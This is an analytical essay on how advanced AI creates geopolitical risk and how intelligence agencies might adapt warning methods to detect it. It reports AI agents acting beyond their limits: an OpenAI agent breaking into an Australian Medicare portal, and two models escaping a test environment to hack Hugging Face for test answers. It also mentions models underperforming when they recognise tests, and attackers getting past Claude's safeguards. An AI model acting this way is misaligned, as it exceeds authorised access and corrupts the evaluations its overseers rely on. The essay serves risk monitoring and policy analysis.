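# Geopolitical risks created by advanced AI, and how security agencies can watch for them

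## What these risks are, and what warning intelligence does

Advanced AI can make relations between states more dangerous. It lowers the cost of cyberattacks and covert propaganda, it may shift power between countries faster than their governments can adjust, and AI systems sometimes act in ways that one government could mistake for another's deliberate act. Security agencies are responsible for noticing such dangers early. These are the government bodies that collect or assess intelligence, or that defend against foreign interference and cyberattack. Their existing method for this is warning intelligence, which American analysts developed in the early Cold War to prevent a surprise Soviet attack.

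An AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks through a series of its own actions on computers. If a company builds one that is good at finding software flaws, the agent could get into a foreign country's networks, by accident or because someone sent it there, and set off an international crisis. That country's government would see the damage before it knew the cause, and would have to decide whom to hold responsible while the damage continued. If it guessed wrong, it might retaliate against a state that had done nothing.

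In *Infinite Potential*, Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) put a version of this to four groups of players at RAND, an American research organisation. Each group acted out a meeting of the US president's senior security advisers. In the first turn, a massive cyberattack had hit the country and the government was struggling with attribution, or establishing who was responsible. The players favoured incompatible responses depending on whether they suspected China, terrorists or an AI agent that nobody controlled. About a week later in game time, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents had done it. These four two-hour games are decent evidence that a guess about the culprit would determine the rest of the response, but they are no evidence of how likely such an attack is, since RAND's own staff wrote the scenario.

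The first half of the sequence has already happened, between allies. Early on 19 June 2026, OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, was running an AI agent internally on a request to research medical spending. The agent failed to get non-public data from one Australian health body, then broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance, and retrieved non-public data there. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from emails and texts that a minister tabled in parliament. OpenAI's security staff had documented the breach by 12 August, after reviewing billions of agent runs. On 10 September they emailed the agency that runs Medicare, but they used an address for tips from the public, and nobody noticed the message until the next afternoon. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email,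 three months after the breach occurred.

The harm was slight. OpenAI's review found no sign that the agent had reached patient records. Hollingworth (2026) reported in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* that the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, nevertheless described the hack in a speech at the United Nations and complained to OpenAI's chief executive about the late disclosure. Australia and the United States are friends, and OpenAI admitted the hack. If the agent had belonged to a laboratory in a rival country, and Australian investigators had found the intrusion on their own, they would have had good reason to call it espionage.

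### The technology

A frontier model is an AI model among the most capable in existence at a given time. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) reports that, as of May 2026, such models could digest large bodies of text, write and debug software, generate realistic synthetic media and help plan operations with many steps, though unevenly. Often the same ability, such as finding weaknesses in a network, helps both defenders and attackers. One common measure of the effort that went into a model is its training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train it. Intelligence analysts are interested in training compute because very large amounts of computing need chips, buildings and electricity, which outsiders may be able to see.

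Many developers keep their best models on servers they control and sell access, but anyone can download an open-weight model's trained parameters and run it. In July 2026, two OpenAI models got out of a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models and datasets, apparently to find the answers to the tests that OpenAI was giving them. Hugging Face's staff first tried to analyse the attack with frontier models from other providers, but the models' safeguards blocked them from submitting real attack code. According to Sherman (2026), in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*, they then turned to GLM 5.2, an open model from the Chinese developer Z.ai. Open-weight models can help defenders respond quickly, but attackers can use them too, with no provider in a position to monitor or refuse their requests.

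### Where the danger comes from

AI can cause trouble between states in three ways, and they leave different evidence behind.

The most familiar risk is deliberate use, in which a state or an armed group uses AI to attack, spy, or run an information operation (an organised and usually covert attempt to change what a population or government believes or does). In November 2025 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, reported that Chinese actors had bypassed the safeguards on its coding tool and used it against 30 companies and government agencies around the world. Lawfare's *Fighting AI Cyberattacks Starts with Knowing They're Happening* (2026) calls this the first known large-scale cyber campaign with minimal human involvement. Intelligence services know how to analyse this kind of threat because it involves an opponent who has a goal and needs time to prepare.

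Competition over AI itself is harder to watch, because it can do harm without anyone launching an attack. It could upset the strategic balance, which is the relative ability of states to coerce, defend against and deter one another. Mitre (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, asked a US Senate subcommittee what the government would do if a leading company announced that its next model could do the work of a million programmers, each as good as the top one percent of human ones. A rival state would then have to consider how long its own networks would stay secure, and whether to act before the model came into use. RAND (2026) divides the contest into five races, including races to develop the technology, turn it into military power and adopt it across the economy. A country can lead in one race and trail in another, so each side could easily misjudge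 the other.

In *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, Chin (2025) traces a path from an AI race to rising tension to war. Chin can name the event that releases the harm from a biological weapon or a cyberattack, but writes that geopolitical risk "could be triggered by any event." Chin compares this to the Cold War, when the rivalry between two superpowers made local wars in Vietnam and Afghanistan larger and more intense than they would otherwise have been. If that comparison is right, the list of possible triggers is endless, and an agency does better to track the tension that would let a small trigger matter. Chin uses "geopolitical risk" only for this indirect kind of harm, which is too narrow for a security agency that has to answer for the other two kinds as well.

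The remaining source is AI systems that act outside their instructions, as in the Medicare and Hugging Face intrusions. No government ordered either one, and there was no hostile plan for a spy to steal. RAND's analysts expect that damaging incidents may become persistent in a world full of autonomous agents. If so, agencies will struggle with the number of real intrusions that have no state behind them, and a state could hide one of its own among them.

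How much attention each source of risk deserves depends on what kind of technology AI is, and people disagree about that. The Federation of American Scientists sorts opinion into three camps. Some consider today's AI overhyped. Others see a powerful but normal technology, comparable to electricity, whose dangers come from careless deployment and from putting more capability in more hands. The rest think current systems may lead to far more autonomous ones that escape human control. People in the second camp will watch hostile states first, while those in the third will want agencies to watch the AI systems themselves. Whichever camp is right about the long run, it is now hard to justify ignoring the systems, because in the summer 2026 incidents two ordinary test and research runs ended with AI systems inside other people's computers.

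### How warning intelligence works

In *Anticipating Surprise* (2002), Cynthia Grabo dates warning intelligence to the years just after the Second World War. She worked on strategic warning in Washington for about three decades and first wrote the book as a classified textbook in the early 1970s. In her account, Pearl Harbor had ended the assumption that wars begin with a declaration, and long-range weapons had made surprise attacks more dangerous. Around 1948, American agencies began listing what the Soviet Union might do before starting a war, so that analysts and collectors would know what to look for.

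By 1959 a small bureaucracy had grown up around these lists. Patton's then-secret article *The Monitoring of War Indicators* describes a National Indications Center with a staff of 25, which gathered possible signs of war from all the major agencies and prepared them for the Watch Committee, a weekly meeting of senior officers. Patton admitted that the procedure was ponderous, but he valued it because people who argued out minor points together every week could settle urgent ones fast. On occasion a conclusion reached the White House within an hour of the summons to meet. He also wanted warning officers to treat every Soviet exercise as a possible deployment or a rehearsal for attack. He knew this was an unbalanced way to read the world, which is one reason he preferred to leave it to a small group of enthusiasts rather than urge it on the whole service.

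Warning analysts distinguish between indicators and indications. An indicator is an event, chosen in advance, that would make a feared development more likely if analysts observed it. An indication is evidence that the indicator has occurred. Patton used "indicator" only for major actions that the Soviets had to take before they were ready to fight, while Grabo used it more loosely for steps that an adversary "should or may take". *A Study in Indications Methodology*, by Ramsey and Boerner, gives an example from the National Indications Center's revised list of 123 indicators. One was active reconnaissance by aircraft, submarines or surface vessels. Analysts had an indication of this when a Soviet TU-95 aircraft flew over the American carrier Constellation.

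*AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) applies the distinction between indicators and indications, along with a scale of warning levels, to loss of control. Loss of control is a state in which people can no longer prevent, constrain or reverse what an AI system does. One of the paper's seven indicators is an AI system that acquires access or resources beyond what its operators authorised. The Medicare breach is an indication of this, though it was not itself a loss of control.

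Warning itself is the judgement that analysts draw from all this and deliver to someone who can act. It comes in two kinds. Strategic warning is inferred from an adversary's preparations and intentions before an attack, so it may arrive weeks or months ahead, while there is still time to change something. Tactical warning comes mostly from radar and other instruments once the attacking forces are already moving, and Ramsey and Boerner reckoned that it would give American forces a few hours at best. The two can be hard to distinguish, and Grabo asks which label would fit a warning issued on the afternoon of 20 August 1968, hours before the Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia. For AI, an alarm that an intruder has entered a hospital's network is tactical, while a judgement in March that a hostile service will have agents able to run hundreds of intrusions at once by the autumn is strategic.

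The lists are only part of the method. Patton grouped his indicators by stage, from long-range preparation to the last hours before an attack. Grabo later reported that most lists had dropped the stages because they misled people. Some of the Soviet units that invaded Czechoslovakia had mobilised and moved to the border in early May, then waited for more than three months. An analyst who took mobilisation for a short-range sign would have expected an invasion in May and relaxed by July. Grabo writes that ticking off items "has never produced warning, and it never will." In her experience, warning comes from long and tedious research into how the opponent prepares, by someone who has kept stray fragments from months ago and sees where they fit. She credits analysts who worked this way with forecasting both the North Korean attack of 1950 and the Chinese intervention that followed. This is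 an insider's testimony about her own profession, and there is no count of false alarms to compare with it.

### Why the method fits AI awkwardly

Grabo argues that an extraordinary military build-up is often the single best sign of intent, because states rarely pay for one without expecting to use it. This inference was a great help to Cold War analysts, since armies are expensive and do little besides fight. It fails for AI. Companies build enormous data centres and train ever more capable models because they hope to make money, and they would do so without any international rivalry. They may also supply the same model to an insurer and an intelligence service in the same week. An analyst can therefore learn something about what a country will be able to do from its build-up of computing capacity, but very little about what it intends to do.

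Because AI is a commercial technology, the evidence of what an AI agent has done also sits in company logs. Embassy staff could see Soviet troop trains for themselves, and Patton planned a list of things to look for from a train window. Anthropic caught the campaign against the 30 targets because it took place on Anthropic's own platform, where the company has staff looking for abuse. If the same attackers had used an open-weight model on their own machines, they would have left no traces there. In the Medicare case, OpenAI had documented the breach four weeks before it told the victim. RAND's players also concluded that the government could see little of the rogue agents' behaviour without information from the owners and operators of the affected networks.

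Speed is another problem. Patton conceded that indicator lists often become obsolete quickly, and that his colleagues had not yet found satisfactory indicators for missiles. He expected to do better once Americans had more experience with missiles of their own. An agency can likewise study AI systems at home, but Patton was waiting for experience of one kind of weapon, whereas a frontier model may have successors before anyone has finished studying it. In February 2026 Tkeshelashvili and colleagues wrote that hard evidence of AI's potential for loss of control did not yet exist. By the end of July AI agents from a leading laboratory had broken into the live systems of a foreign government and of another company. Unauthorised access was still a useful indicator after those five months because it is a behaviour. An indicator tied to a particular model or test score would have become obsolete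 much sooner. The Federation of American Scientists recommends asking of any AI policy whether the evidence that could change it will arrive in time, and agencies can usefully ask the same about an indicator.

The most serious problem is the lack of precedent. Grabo's analysts based their indicator lists on long historical precedent, knowledge of the particular country's military doctrine, and that country's behaviour in a recent war or crisis. She valued the last of these above theory, and American analysts refined their lists after watching the Soviets prepare to invade Czechoslovakia. Nobody has watched a state prepare to exploit a decisive lead in AI, or prepare to stop a rival from getting one. Without such cases, Tkeshelashvili and colleagues relied on closed-door discussions, interviews with researchers, published incidents and two simulated crises. Those are sensible substitutes,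 but a simulation reflects what its designers and players expect, so it leaves out the developments that would surprise them.

Analysts have more past evidence for some of these risks than for others. States have run cyberattacks and information operations for decades, and most of what analysts know about them still holds when AI does part of the work. Evidence about AI agents acting outside their instructions has begun to accumulate. The tabled emails from Canberra are an early example, and they show, sometimes to the minute, how long an ordinary government takes to learn that a foreign company's software has broken into its systems. There is still no comparable record for a sudden shift in the strategic balance.

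## How to turn a risk into indicators

Analysts need to choose indicators for a specific development they fear, because they cannot watch for AI risk in general. They also need an explanation of how that development would happen and some idea of how often the same signs appear when nothing is wrong. The most damaging mistake is to leave a danger off the initial list, because an agency rarely collects evidence about dangers it hasn't listed.

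### Choosing the risks

RAND has published a short checklist that makes a good starting point. It concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds human ability across a wide variety of cognitive tasks. Jim Mitre and Joel Predd drew it up in a paper of February 2025, and Mitre presented it to the Senate the following month as five hard problems for national security:

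1. Wonder weapons. One country suddenly gains a decisive military capability. Mitre's example is a system so good at finding holes in enemy networks that its owner could launch a cyberattack and leave the enemy unable to hit back in kind.
2. Systemic shifts. AI changes the terms of military competition, for instance whether it is easier to hide or to find, or whether a few precise weapons beat many cheap ones. Countries that adapt well gain influence over those that do not.
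3. Empowered nonexperts. AI coaches people without training through the steps of making a dangerous weapon, such as a virulent piece of malware.
4. Artificial entities. An AI system acts with so much autonomy that governments have to treat it as an independent actor, possibly one that resists being switched off.
5. Instability. The race to build AGI raises tension until a government arms or strikes because of what it believes a rival is about to achieve, whether or not the belief is true.

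Mitre offered the five problems as a rubric for judging America's defence strategy. An inspector could judge an agency's watch list the same way, by checking which indicators cover each problem. Mitre has also warned that progress on one problem can make another worse. For example, a government that restricts access to a powerful model to keep it from would-be terrorists also hides it from rival states, which then have more reason to fear a wonder weapon.

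The checklist omits covert propaganda because it does not require anything as advanced as AGI. It also omits wars that do not begin between great powers. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, argue that researchers have neglected civil wars, proxy wars and fights involving armed groups. As AI improves, such wars could draw great powers in on opposite sides, teach fighters skills that terrorists later use, or push governments into deploying AI systems they cannot properly control. The paper's examples include Sudan, where six outside states are involved and Russian and American naval forces operate near each other, and India and Pakistan, which for the first time have opposing great powers as patrons.

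This is a good argument for adding small wars to the list, but it does not show how high they should rank, because Kempkey and colleagues never estimate the risk of a direct great-power war for comparison. They call an increase in risk "highly likely" without saying how large it would be, and their argument depends on smaller states and armed groups getting capable AI. They regard the link to loss of control as speculative. Still, agencies already follow these wars for other reasons, so adding a few questions about AI would take little extra work.

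### Two views of how fast AI changes the world

The order of priority depends on how quickly AI turns into power. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) reconstructs the reasoning of people who expect one country or company to win outright. They expect AI systems to take over most of the work of AI research. Progress would then no longer depend on the number of human experts, so whoever got there first would keep pulling further ahead, even from a small lead. The leader would use its AI to design and produce new weapons and defences, until it could disarm its opponents with little loss to itself. Some of these people think a lead of a few months could be enough.

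An agency that accepted this reasoning would concentrate on a handful of companies and the governments behind them. It would track how much of each laboratory's research is already done by AI systems, whether the gap between the best developer and the next is growing, and whether a government has started moving a laboratory's work into secret facilities. Because quarterly reviews would be too slow, it would check these indicators more often, along with any signs that a rival was considering attacking the leading project before it succeeded.

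Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, also expect AI to improve quickly, but they think people and organisations will change more slowly and so set the pace of its effects. In their example, AI may well speed up drug discovery, but new drugs still have to go through clinical trials that take years. An agency that agreed would track adoption by checking whether a rival's armed forces were buying AI systems in quantity, retraining officers and rewriting their procedures. At home it would check how fast hospitals and power companies fix known flaws, since Kapoor and colleagues consider resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks.

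Mitre told the Senate that, in military history, adopting a new technology well has tended to matter more than inventing it first. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026) reports that participants at a September 2025 roundtable in the US Capitol thought American companies often emphasise frontier breakthroughs, while China's "AI Plus" strategy puts more weight on spreading AI through existing industries. An agency that compared only the two countries' best models might conclude that China was safely behind and overlook a Chinese lead in using AI.

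The case for a decisive winner depends on how well AI can do AI research by itself, so people on both sides have reason to measure it. Kapoor and colleagues model progress differently from most forecasters who expect a sudden acceleration, but they want to test claims of such an acceleration to get early warning. They distinguish open-ended tasks from tasks where success is easy to verify, on which AI has advanced rapidly. In their first trials of open-ended research, expert reviewers rejected the papers that frontier agents had written. They plan to repeat the trials regularly as models improve. Security agencies should also run such trials regularly, because the results can go out of date within months.

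The roundtable's participants wanted signposts of the same kind, such as whether a system can automate research and development, work alone for long periods or contribute meaningfully to military decisions. They saw little value in academic tests such as the American law-school entrance exam. *AI National Security Scenarios*, the report of a workshop, urges governments to prepare for the full range of possible developments, including AGI within five years. An agency can prepare for that range and still decide in advance what would change its priorities. For example, it could move staff towards watching the laboratories if expert reviewers began accepting the agents' papers, and away from them if two more years of better models made no visible difference to how armies and ministries work.

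### Writing the pathway as a chain of events

The next step is to define the feared development precisely enough that two analysts would agree on whether it had happened. Ramsey and Boerner asked five experienced judges to score 28 of the National Indications Center's indicators against seven hypotheses about hostile action, ranging from a premeditated surprise attack to a diplomatic crisis with no military intent. The judges agreed closely on many indicators and hardly at all on others. When they explained their scores, it turned out that they had sometimes understood the name of a hypothesis differently, and much of that disagreement disappeared once they settled the meaning. Ramsey and Boerner then defined each hypothesis in the same terms: who attacks, where, with how much surprise, with which forces and weapons, against what targets, and after what diplomatic moves.

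The same formula works for AI. The hypothesis "Country A's military intelligence service uses AI agents to cut off electricity in country B within six months, during their border dispute" gives an analyst something to look for. "A hostile state uses AI for cyberattacks" is useless because it is already true.

Once the outcome is fixed, the analyst works backwards from it. Chin splits a risk into a hazard (a potential source of harm), an event that releases it and a consequence, then draws the steps between them. In the biological weapons example, a developer builds and releases a tool for designing organisms, and a malicious actor uses it to design an agent, then produces and releases that agent. Each step before the last gives agencies a chance to notice the threat while there is still time to act. Chin assigns no probabilities. Each diagram also follows a single scenario, so an analyst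 who copied one would miss other routes to the same harm.

Kempkey and colleagues write one of their pathways as a multiplication. With their symbols put into words, it reads:

great-power wars per year = smaller wars per year × share in which great powers back opposite sides × share of those that create pressure to escalate × share of those in which de-escalation fails

They call the result a probability, but it is strictly an expected number of wars per year, because the first factor is a rate. They prefer to apply the model to particular pairs of countries. As an invented example, if ten smaller wars start each year, great powers take opposite sides in 10% of them, 20% of those create pressure to escalate, and de-escalation fails in 5% of those cases, the result is 0.01 great-power wars per year, or one per century. The risk doubles if de-escalation fails in 10% of cases instead of 5%,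 or if twenty smaller wars start each year instead of ten. Everyone would notice the extra wars, but diplomacy that works 90% of the time looks much like diplomacy that works 95% of the time.

So the last link needs the closest monitoring. The United States and the Soviet Union fought many proxy wars without ever fighting each other, which Kempkey and colleagues attribute to crisis management that succeeded, sometimes barely. It relied on direct communication, hours to make decisions, some distance between the great powers and the forces they sponsored, and a shared understanding of what would provoke nuclear war. The researchers expect AI to weaken several of these conditions. The table gives untested examples of what an agency might look for at each link.

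| Link | What an agency might observe | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| A smaller war starts or widens | Mobilisation, refugees, new arms deliveries | A yearly round of raids that dies down again |
| Great powers back opposite sides | Their advisers, drones or targeting software turn up with each army | Ordinary arms sales |
| Pressure to escalate grows | Their own forces operate close together, and proxies use autonomous weapons that no patron can call off | Routine patrols and trials |
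| De-escalation fails | Faked orders or footage circulate, hotline calls go unanswered, leaders have minutes where they used to have hours | Silence while negotiators talk elsewhere |

Some links, especially a leader's decision to attack, are nearly always hidden, so the analyst has to rely on indicators for the links on either side. Links also unfold at very different speeds. Chin recalls the crash of 6 May 2010, when trading algorithms reacted to one very large sale and American share indices plunged and recovered in less than half an hour. Nobody could have given useful warning in those minutes, but regulators could have tracked traders' growing reliance on algorithms over the preceding years.

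Exercises help analysts find links they would otherwise miss. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes a series in which each scenario is both an acute crisis and a signpost on the way to a world that AI has transformed. After the game, the organisers can ask players what they wish they had known a month earlier and use the answers as draft indicators.

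### Setting a baseline and a threshold

A baseline is the normal level of an indicator, against which analysts measure a change. Kempkey and colleagues cite figures that show why the choice of baseline matters. Mexican cartels carried out 5 drone attacks in 2020, 107 in 2021, 233 in 2022, and 260 in the first six months of 2023. An alarm set at 100 attacks a year would have gone off in 2021 and stayed on ever since, so it could not have signalled any further increase. An alarm for any year in which attacks at least doubled would have gone off in both 2021 and 2022, and would stop once growth slowed. But it would miss an indicator that rose by 40% every year, even though that indicator would grow more than fivefold in five years.

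Counts also depend on how people record and report incidents. If police start to record drone attacks as a separate category, the number jumps even if the cartels change nothing. Similarly, an agency that hears of three AI agents breaking into computers in a month cannot yet tell whether break-ins have increased or companies have just begun to report them. It should start counting now so that it has a baseline for later months.

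The right threshold for an alert depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Suppose that failing to alert before a real attack does nine times as much harm as a needless alert, which causes overtime and strained relations. Alerting is then the better choice once the probability of an attack exceeds 1/(1+9), or 10%. The threshold can be lower for responses that do little harm if the suspicion is wrong. An agency can ask a company for its logs on a 3% suspicion, but it needs far better grounds to disconnect a port from the internet. The people who would have to act should help choose these numbers before a case arises.

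### Weighing the evidence

From 1967, the CIA studied whether its analysts could do this more systematically with Bayes' theorem, a rule for revising a probability when new evidence arrives. Zlotnick, in *Bayes' Theorem for Intelligence Analysis*, describes the version that they tested:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds before the new evidence, and the posterior odds are the odds after it. The likelihood ratio is how much more often the evidence appears when the feared development is under way than when it is not. Zlotnick's example is a report of foreign troops moving to a border. If an analyst thinks such a move is twice as likely before a war as at other times, the ratio is 2. The analyst has to estimate how likely war is only once, at the start.

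Here is an example with invented numbers. An agency thinks there is a 5% chance, or odds of 1 to 19, that a hostile service is preparing to attack the country's ports with AI agents. Then port operators report a burst of probing on their networks. Such a burst occurs in 60% of cases where an attack is coming and in 20% of cases where none is, so the likelihood ratio is 60/20, or 3. The odds become 3 to 19, a probability of 3/22, or about 14%, which is above the 10% threshold. The agency then sees a second, independent sign with a likelihood ratio of 4, which raises the odds to 12 to 19 and the probability to 12/31, or about 39%. After two fairly good signs, the probability of an attack is almost eight times the original estimate, but there is still probably no attack coming.

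The second multiplication is valid only if the signs are independent, meaning that the first sign makes the second no more likely, both when an attack is coming and when none is. Suppose instead that the second sign is an allied service's warning, based on the same port operators' logs. The warning adds no new evidence, so the probability should stay at 14%. An analyst who counts the probing twice gets odds of 9 to 19, or 32%. If a newspaper picks up the story and the analyst counts it a third time, the odds rise to 27 to 19, or 59%.

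Two signs can also have a common cause even when they come from different sources. If somebody releases an open-weight model that is good at hacking, probing increases and more stolen passwords come up for sale, whether or not any state is planning an attack. An analyst who has already counted the probing must then ask how much more often, among cases that show probing, the passwords appear when an attack is coming than when none is. That ratio may be close to 1. Kempkey and colleagues have the same problem, because the spread of AI capability drives several of their pathways. They point out the shared causes but do not try to correct for them. They also note that pathways may reinforce one another, in which case treating each separately underestimates the total.

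Fisk's *The Sino-Soviet Border Dispute* describes a practical method. In August 1969, some American intelligence officers expected the Soviet Union to attack China within a month. The CIA asked six senior analysts how probable this was, and their answers ranged from 20% to 85%. Each week in September, the analysts listed the events that had influenced them, and the organisers merged the lists. For example, when one analyst listed a Soviet diplomatic probe about American reactions to a war, and another listed a war-related contact between American and Soviet officials, the organisers combined the two into a single entry. The analysts then judged how probable each event would be if war was coming and if it was not. These judgements were used to calculate a second estimate, to compare with the analysts' intuitive one.

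No attack came, so any method that produced lower estimates that month would look better in retrospect. For five of the six analysts, the calculated estimates had always been lower than the intuitive ones, but the sixth analyst's were higher. The question was also less clear than it should have been. Fisk describes the feared event variously as an attempt to destroy China's nuclear capabilities, a nuclear attack on China and a Sino-Soviet war, which are not equally likely.

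Fisk thought the main benefit was a record of how each analyst had reasoned. During the month, the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, travelled to Peking. One analyst treated the visit as irrelevant, while another saw it as a strong sign that there would be no war. In an ordinary meeting, they might have argued for an hour without discovering this difference. The method did less to bring the analysts into agreement, because their initial estimates were so far apart. Evidence with a ratio of 3 moves an analyst who began at 20% to 43%, and one who began at 85% to 94%.

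Zlotnick found other difficulties that also arise in following AI. Sources may be wrong. If the port operators' reports of probing are correct only four times in five, whether or not the probing happened, the likelihood ratio falls from 3 to 1.75 and the 14% becomes about 8%. Even the most alarming evidence can do little to separate one explanation from another. By the time a large country moves troops towards a small neighbour, it has usually been threatening that neighbour for weeks, and the only peaceful explanation left is that it is applying extreme pressure. Troop movements fit that explanation nearly as well as they fit an invasion, so the ratio is close to 1. Some statements also influence events more than they reveal them. In 1962 President Kennedy publicly warned the Soviet Union against putting missiles in Cuba, hoping to deter it. An analyst who applied the formula mechanically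 would have taken his warnings as a sign that missiles were coming.

The CIA's practitioners also had doubts about the method. *Bayesian Analysis for Intelligence* reports that it gave less satisfying results on the Middle East than on two simpler problems. With AI, the numbers are the weakest part, because there is no record of past cases to base a 60% or a 20% on. An agency can still use the formula to see which of its guesses the conclusion depends on, and to catch double counting much more easily.

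### Counting false alarms

Percentages can obscure how often a good test raises false alarms, so counts are easier to work with. Suppose an agency tests 200 suspicious events in a year, and a hostile state is behind 2 of them. The test catches 90% of the real cases and wrongly flags 5% of the others. On average, it raises 1.8 true alarms and 9.9 false ones (5% of 198), so only about 15% of its alarms (1.8 of 11.7) are real.

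Catching every real case would raise the share of alarms that are real only to 17%, while halving the false positives would raise it to 27%. The more serious worry is that AI will change the number of events. If autonomous agents cause ten times as many intrusions and only 2 are hostile, as before, the same test gives about 102 alarms, of which 1.8 are real, or fewer than one in fifty. Staff will stop believing the test even though it is as accurate as before.

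Hospitals had a similar problem with a tool from the software company Epic that was supposed to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alerts, according to Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute.

The usual answer is a second, slower check. Suppose investigators look into all 11.7 alarms using different evidence, and confirm 90% of the real ones and wrongly confirm 10% of the false ones. About 1.6 real alarms and 1 false one remain, so 62% of the alarms that reach a minister are real. The second check delays warnings, and the agency now misses about one real case in five on average.

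Testing a whole warning system is harder. Zlotnick pointed out that next week usually looks like this week, so a forecaster who always predicts no change will nearly always be right. A fair test has to include the rare surprises, and it takes many years to collect enough of them. Agencies can at least record every alarm and what happened afterward.

### Early signs, late signs and a two-layer proposal

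A leading indicator changes before the feared development, and a lagging one changes during it or afterwards. The number of state-based armed conflicts is a lagging indicator of how violent the world has become. It reached 61 in 2024, the highest since the series began in 1946. A rise in the share of weapons that can fire without human approval would be a leading indicator of accidental escalation. Early signs tend to have low likelihood ratios because many innocent developments also produce them. Late signs are convincing but leave little time to act. An agency needs some of both, with the early ones triggering precautions that take little money or effort.

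*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, July 2026) proposes a two-layer early warning system that uses this combination. The proposal is modeled on banking regulation. Before the 2008 financial crisis, supervisors examined banks one by one and missed the risks building up across all of them. Afterwards, an international agreement called Basel III made banks hold larger reserves against riskier business, and more still during a credit boom. Mehta wants something similar for the AI systems that laboratories use internally, which would include the agent in the Medicare breach.

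The first layer moves information to people who can act on it. Laboratory staff, outside testers and government evaluators would report dangerous capabilities, signs of unwanted autonomy, security breaches and faults in a model's training to a government clearinghouse. The clearinghouse would rank the reports by severity and pass each one to a standing group of defenders, with separate groups for cyber, biological and chemical threats, loss of control, and the theft or sabotage of models. Each group would have agreed on its responses in advance, from isolating a network to alerting the National Security Council. Under this system, OpenAI would have had an official recipient for its report of the Medicare breach. Mehta leaves cooperation between countries to agreements that do not exist yet.

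The second layer uses three measures to decide how tightly a laboratory must control a system. One estimates how much damage a misbehaving model could do:

compute at risk = training compute × autonomy × reach

Autonomy and reach are scored from 0 to 1, where 1 is the most autonomous or most widely deployed system in the industry. A model in a sealed test environment has almost no reach and would score close to zero, so Mehta sets a minimum score for very capable models. The Hugging Face attack, in which two models escaped such an environment, supports this choice. Another measure counts the hours experts have spent trying to make the model misbehave, with less credit where the testers lacked independence or access. In an illustrative weighting, an hour with full access to the model's internals counts in full, and an hour through an ordinary public interface counts as a fifth. The third measure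 scores how consistently the model keeps to its safety rules under pressure. A poor result would lead to stricter isolation, fewer tools, slower deployment or more audits.

These measures cover past events, over a window of weeks to a few quarters, so Mehta adds forward-looking triggers. If a model crosses a danger threshold that the laboratory declared beforehand, controls tighten at once. The clearinghouse would also look for patterns that no single company can see, such as one trick that defeats the safeguards of two laboratories within the same reporting period. As in the port example, analysts would have to check whether the two failures are independent. If both laboratories built on the same underlying model, the failures are one piece of evidence about that model, though other products may also share the weakness.

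The first layer is more useful to a security agency, and it could work without the second. The second layer's measures cover what a model might do by accident and don't show what a government intends. Mehta acknowledges that they are estimates based on other estimates and could create false assurance. Nobody has tried the system, even in an exercise, and neither of the two American bodies that Mehta names as possible hosts has the power to demand reports. The plan also depends on major laboratories complying, so an agency would learn nothing more about a hostile country's laboratories.

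### Signs of a bad list

Some indicators appear in every scenario. Ramsey and Boerner found that their judges gave limited war and guerrilla war very similar scores across a set of eight indicators, so those indicators could do little to tell the two apart. In AI, the construction of large data centres and speeches about national leadership in technology are poor signs of hostile intent for the same reason. A simple test is to ask the analyst to describe a peaceful world in which the indicator would be absent. If the analyst can't, the indicator's likelihood ratio is about 1 and it should not count as evidence.

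Other indicators are easy to fake. The old American list included a sudden shift to softer Soviet propaganda during a crisis. Ramsey and Boerner thought this might be an attempt to lull the United States before an attack, so an opponent who knew how analysts read the sign could have raised or avoided alarm at will. Test scores for AI models have a similar weakness. Mehta cites research in which models deliberately did worse when they recognised a test, and expects companies to improve their numbers without reducing the danger, as banks did when regulators let them calculate their own risks. One of Mehta's safeguards is to publish a company's own figure next to one that follows standard rules, so that outsiders can see any gap. Agencies should also favour signs that an opponent could fake only at great expense, or could not avoid giving while preparing to act.

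The most common fault may be that agencies never remove old indicators from the list. Zlotnick observed that evidence about a government's policy becomes less reliable over time because governments change their minds. In the summer of 1962, for example, Soviet leaders said publicly that their military aid to Cuba was purely defensive. Even an analyst who believed them could not rely on that assurance indefinitely. Indicators also become outdated, and those concerning AI do so faster. Mehta proposes reviewing the reporting categories at least once a year, with an emergency procedure for new kinds of risk. An agency could go further and give every indicator an expiry date, after which someone has to justify keeping it. If an alarm has been on for two years and no one has acted, either its threshold is wrong or it describes what is now normal.

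## Who collects the evidence, and within what limits

Private companies hold much of the best evidence about dangerous uses of AI, and agencies with different legal powers hold most of the rest. For each indicator, an agency needs to know who would see the first sign, how soon they would report it, and what might tempt them to keep quiet or exaggerate. The table gives rough answers for five groups. The delays are estimates, and individual cases can be much faster or slower.

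| Observer | Best access | Likely delay | Blind spots | Conflict of interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI companies | How customers and the company's own agents use its models | Days to months before outsiders hear | Downloaded open-weight models, other companies' models | Disclosure invites lawsuits, regulation and lost sales |
| Evaluation institutes | What a model can do in tests | Weeks, often close to the model's release | Models that companies withhold, users' intentions | They depend on companies for access |
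| Signals and human intelligence | Foreign laboratories, armed forces and leaders' plans | Minutes for an intercepted message, years to recruit a source | Projects where they have no source | Bigger threats bring bigger budgets |
| Foreign-interference units | Coordinated activity on public platforms | Days to months | Private chats, campaigns run through local people | Their findings can help or hurt the party in power |
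| Open-source researchers | Buildings, purchases, job adverts, papers, public posts | Days to months | Anything indoors or secret | Funders' interests, the need for attention |

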